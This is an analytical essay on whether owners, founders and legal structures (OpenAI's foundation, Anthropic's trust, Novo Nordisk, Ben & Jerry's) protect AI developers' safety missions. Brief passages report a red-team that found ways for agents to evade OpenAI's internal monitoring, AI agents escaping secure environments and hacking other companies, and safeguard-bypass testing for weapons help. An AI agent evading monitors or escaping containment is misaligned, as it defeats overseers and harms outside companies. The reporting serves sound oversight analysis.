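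The Pentagon deal is weaker evidence for the claim about owners than it looks, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements under different owners. But Anthropic refused, so competition for military contracts didn't force every developer to accept the same terms. Military policy is also only part of safety culture, since a company can sell to the Pentagon and still test its models carefully.

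### The safety staff who left OpenAI

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers without being sold. In late 2020 and early 2021, a group of senior employees left and founded Anthropic. The group included Dario Amodei, who had led research, and Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei said the disagreement was about how to build and sell AI, not whether to sell it. He denied the common assumption that the group had objected to the influence of Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

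A second wave of departures followed the success of ChatGPT and the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. In July of that year, OpenAI had set up a team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune that August that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left.

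This resembles the pattern in *Labor Pains*, where long-serving employees left after leaders changed the founders' plan. It also fits the claim that people carry a culture with them, since Anthropic's founders made safety the stated purpose of their company. The claim isn't completely right, though, because OpenAI's safety work hasn't collapsed and Anthropic's hasn't stayed as strict as its founders intended.

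In 2023 Anthropic made its most important safety promise, which was not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped the promise in February 2026 because of competition, even though its founders were still in charge and no outside buyer had taken control. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors raced ahead.

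Other developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond, contain similar qualifications. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Three developers with different owners have thus made their own caution depend on that of their rivals, which is good evidence for the claim about competition.

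### How the developers compared in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company scored above a C+ overall. The weakest category was existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The best grade in that category was a D+, and six companies failed.

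In a narrower test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tried to get around the safeguards of four models under identical conditions and estimated how much it would cost an attacker to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The scores in the table come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The scale runs to 4.3, and a C is worth 2.0.

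| Developer | Who controls it | Index result | Model in the safeguard test | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders and a trust | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards held |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards held |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Failed for under $300 |
| xAI | SpaceX | F | Grok 4.5 | Failed for under $300 |

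The table doesn't clearly support the claim about owners. The two developers inside larger companies did worse, but DeepSeek and Mistral also received an F, and neither belongs to a larger technology company. Google DeepMind came third of nine after 12 years under Google. The differences between developers may depend more on what their founders cared about, as the Stanford study would suggest, than on who owns them now.

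The index also favors companies that publish a lot. Reviewers relied mostly on public documents, disclosures and news reports, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. An F may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as well as carelessness, and a company may not follow the good policies it publishes.

Outside evaluators can check this if a developer lets them in. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organizations may publish independently, but OpenAI jointly sets the scope of the work with them and can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

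One early test shows why such access matters. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning when they began, a gap that no document in the public index would have revealed. OpenAI now monitors all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

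The two highest-ranked developers have also had serious incidents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, yet both companies failed to contain their own agents. The incidents don't prove that these two were more careless than others, because less open developers may have had similar failures without reporting them.

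Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the index's reviewers also criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 girls. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He argued that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision.

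### Microsoft's draft rules for its own models

Microsoft, which owns data centers that OpenAI depends on, now develops its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for those models. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

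Microsoft's decision to write such rules suggests that culture doesn't simply follow the owner, or that owners of data centers care about more than sales. But the rules may also be good for business. Companies that give a model access to their files and payment systems want to be able to stop it, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be working for someone else. The people in charge may matter too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind and sat on Google's oversight board for its research.

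The draft shows what Microsoft intends, but not how its models behave. The company had not used it in training when it published it, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Microsoft can also change rules it wrote for itself, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. A better test will come when following the code would delay an important product.

### Whether safety gives large companies an advantage

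Safety procedures were one of the six complementary assets that Azoulay and colleagues expected to favor incumbents. They argue that strict safety requirements could strengthen market leaders. They compare this with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, after which the market for services that websites buy became more concentrated.

The argument is strongest for costs that don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a required testing program costs $300 million a year. That is half of a developer's revenue if it earns $600 million a year, but less than 1 percent if it earns $60 billion. The smaller company might have to sell itself to a larger one or build its products on a larger company's model. The testing requirement could then cause the kind of change of control that puts a safety culture at risk.

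So far, size and money have not been enough to put a company ahead on safety. Google is far richer than Anthropic and OpenAI, but it ranked below both in the index, and its model did worse than theirs in FAR.AI's test. xAI failed in both. A large company can't count on keeping the ability to make models safer, because much of that ability belongs to researchers who can change employers, as the departures from OpenAI showed. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that uses only defenses developers already have in place, which suggests that companies with weaker safety practices could copy at least some of what the leading ones do.

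Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer small, however, and they would gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. This gives them a commercial reason to support safety requirements, but the requirements can still be useful, because without a common rule, a developer that delays a release to fix a problem risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A law could limit the burden on newcomers by requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models, or it could fund public testing facilities that any developer could use.

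## Legal structures meant to protect a founding mission

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google and then spent years asking for legal independence. OpenAI and Anthropic instead wrote protections into their legal structures before they took most of their investors' money. Both let outsiders buy a share of the profits but left the power to appoint directors with someone else. Investors have put in very large sums on such terms, so founders can evidently take outside money without giving up formal control. That control is less secure if others can amend the rules or apply pressure by quitting or withholding money.

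### Why OpenAI's board could not remove Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. By 2019 it wanted more money for compute than donors would give, so it created a business that could offer investors a return. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and chose its own members. Investors had no vote, and OpenAI capped their profits. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their original stake, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

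On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Although no investor could legally overrule them, Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

The board lost because most of what made OpenAI valuable could leave. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had publicly offered them jobs. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models in its own data centers and had a license to use them, so it could have continued much of the work. Many employees also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Although neither had a vote, Microsoft and the staff together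 were in a similar position to the distributor in the earlier bargaining example, which could earn 80 alone and ended up with 90 of the 100.

The directors could still have refused to back down. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if OpenAI had collapsed, its research would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. A board in this position has good reason to back down even if it cares only about the mission.

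The episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. An independent review found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety. They also told employees very little about their reasons. If they had been able to point to a specific danger, they might have kept more of the staff's support.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. In October it completed a different restructuring, which made the business a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds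 26 percent of the stock and can appoint and remove every director.

OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' profits. Suppose those capped profits would have totaled $300 billion and investors were paid first. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion for its 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out only $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms and would now get $78 billion. (This ignores the foundation's right to extra shares if the stock price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.) The nonprofit therefore gave up much of what it would have received if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful, in return for a share of the proceeds from a more ordinary success, and kept its formal decision rights.

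An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

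Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee overruled him, employees could threaten to leave, as they did after his dismissal in 2023, but they would have less reason to because a delayed model would be a smaller loss.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of stock, which almost completely separate rights to income from voting rights. Besides its record share sale in November 2026, the company raised another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

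| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company of seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
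| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes regardless of how much of the company they own. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. The article's figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the seven founders own about 10 percent of the company. After giving away 80 percent of that, they would own about 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes.

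Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' votes. If a majority can't agree, the votes follow the split among Class A shares. The founders' share expires once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, who can replace only about a third of the directors at each election.

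The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can appoint four of the company's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, so it has to work mainly through the directors it chooses. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) overstates the trust's direct power by describing it as able to stop company decisions.

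### Who can change the trust's powers

The trust's share has no expiration date, but its powers are not necessarily permanent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that an older charter set thresholds of 75 and 85 percent for changing them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force in early October 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent. However, loops assumed that the trust's agreement, which was still secret, did give them a way.

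Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Public shareholders can't do so alone, and neither can Amazon or Google. The trust therefore protects the mission well against investors but less well against leaders and staff who agree with each other. When OpenAI's leaders and staff were united in November 2023, they had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's could use their votes.

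Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a rival loses the Class E stock. This keeps competitors' staff from voting, but it would do little to discourage a walkout, because Class E stock pays nothing. Suppliers also have influence without votes, since the milestones for Google's funding can be revenue targets.

### Critics and defenders of Anthropic's structure

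The outside lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust defended it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They wrote that the company's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted the company's governance to help make AI development safe. The trust started with one of five board seats and was to gain a majority later, so trustees and investors had time to get used to the arrangement.

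Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, defends public benefit corporations with the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have violated their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Gadinis told the Associated Press that a public benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

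Directors' freedom to weigh several interests also makes the duty hard to enforce. They can justify almost any decision, including one that favors profit, and benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance those interests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

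Other critics doubt the trust's independence. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is partly a gamble on the trustees' character. He also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be fully independent, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it.

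The trust had also been slow to use its main power, appointing directors. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. Until someone filled it, the trust had no majority. The board had three trust appointees and three other directors, and loops notes that the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Anthropic's structure is new, but Danish companies have separated voting control from rights to profits for generations. In 1922 the physiologist August Krogh got the University of Toronto's permission to make insulin in Scandinavia. His laboratory later became part of the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the company's shares but about 77 percent of the votes. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the shares that carry extra votes. Danish authorities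 supervise the foundation and must approve changes to its statutes.

The foundation used its power in fall 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs. It wanted to replace more of the company's directors than the board would accept. The chairman and six other directors stepped down, and shareholders elected the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation prevailed. Novo Nordisk would have kept its factories, patents and drug approvals no matter who resigned, and no partner was ready to hire its whole staff.

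Foundation ownership also seems to work for ordinary companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse than other listed companies. But founders may have been more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation, so the structure may not have caused these results.

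These foundations can also adapt when a company needs outside money. The Carlsberg Foundation once had to own a majority of the brewer's stock. A 2007 amendment lowered the minimum to a quarter, as long as the foundation kept 51 percent of the votes. This allowed Carlsberg to sell new shares to help pay for a large acquisition.

However, Danish foundations seldom have to choose between their mission and their income. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give its companies a stable owner and to fund science and charity, and higher profits help with both. It replaced Novo Nordisk's board for commercial reasons. A foundation that had to give up billions in sales to prevent an accident would face much more resistance from other shareholders and staff.

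### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its social mission by contract when Unilever bought the company in 2000. The merger agreement gave control of that mission to an independent board that chose most of its own members, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the budget.

The arrangement lasted two decades before a serious conflict. The board sued Unilever in 2022 over sales in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the two sides settled that year. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations to groups the chair had chosen under the settlement (Fortune, 2024).

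Unilever could put pressure on Ben & Jerry's without a vote on the mission. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports the board's allegations that in 2025 Unilever removed the brand's chief executive without the consultation the agreement required, audited the brand's charitable foundation and withheld money.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum, the new parent of Ben & Jerry's, introduced a nine-year term limit for the brand's directors that counted past service, which forced out three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January 2026 six of the eight directors had left and the remaining two had ties to Magnum or Unilever. The board alleged that the new bylaws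 also let Magnum hold board meetings with no independent directors present, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth, Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. Former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026), so they could win back some of what they lost. In practice, the parent company had already taken over the board, and the directors were challenging this from outside it.

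### What the lasting arrangements share

| Structure | Who appoints directors | Who can amend the rules | Who can apply pressure without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | The same board, under state supervision | Staff, Microsoft and other investors |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation and the company, within their agreements with two states | Staff, investors and suppliers |
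| Anthropic since November 2026 | The trust for a majority, mainly the founders for the rest | The founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Suppliers and customers |
| Novo Nordisk | Mainly the foundation, through its votes | For the foundation's statutes, its board with official approval | Other shareholders, by selling |
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent directors, until the parent changed the rules | In practice the parent, though former directors dispute this | The parent, through money and management |

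Novo Nordisk's foundation has votes in the company, while Ben & Jerry's board had a promise from its owner, Unilever, and had to go to court when Unilever broke it. The foundation also earns its own dividends, so the company's managers can't cut off its funding, as Unilever allegedly did to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Nobody inside the company can rewrite the foundation's statutes to escape its control. Most of what makes Novo Nordisk valuable also stays with the company during a dispute.

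OpenAI's new structure has the first of these protections and some of the third, because the attorneys general can enforce their agreements. Anthropic's trust also has votes, but it has no profits of its own, and the people it oversees may be able to change its powers. Neither company has solved the problem of researchers leaving. A frontier AI developer's data centers usually belong to suppliers, and much of its know-how is in its employees' heads, so it can lose its capabilities more easily than a drug company can.

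### Keeping the founders or keeping the mission

Anthropic's Class F share keeps the founders in control whatever they decide to do. Shareholders couldn't outvote them whether they delayed a dangerous model or released one too early, so the share protects the mission only as long as the founders still hold to it.

The founders have already changed their commitment once, by dropping their main safety promise in February 2026. The trust could not yet stop them through the board, because its appointees did not outnumber the other directors. According to the dates in loops and Popular AI, the trust's fourth appointee joined in April and another of its appointees left in May, so they held a majority for less than two months before October.

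A legal structure can protect a mission from the company's founders only if someone else can overrule them and knows when to do so. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but regards it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They may be better at recognizing a conflict of interest than a flaw in a safety test. In September 2026 OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, as a director. He can also attend the company's board meetings, but can't vote at them.
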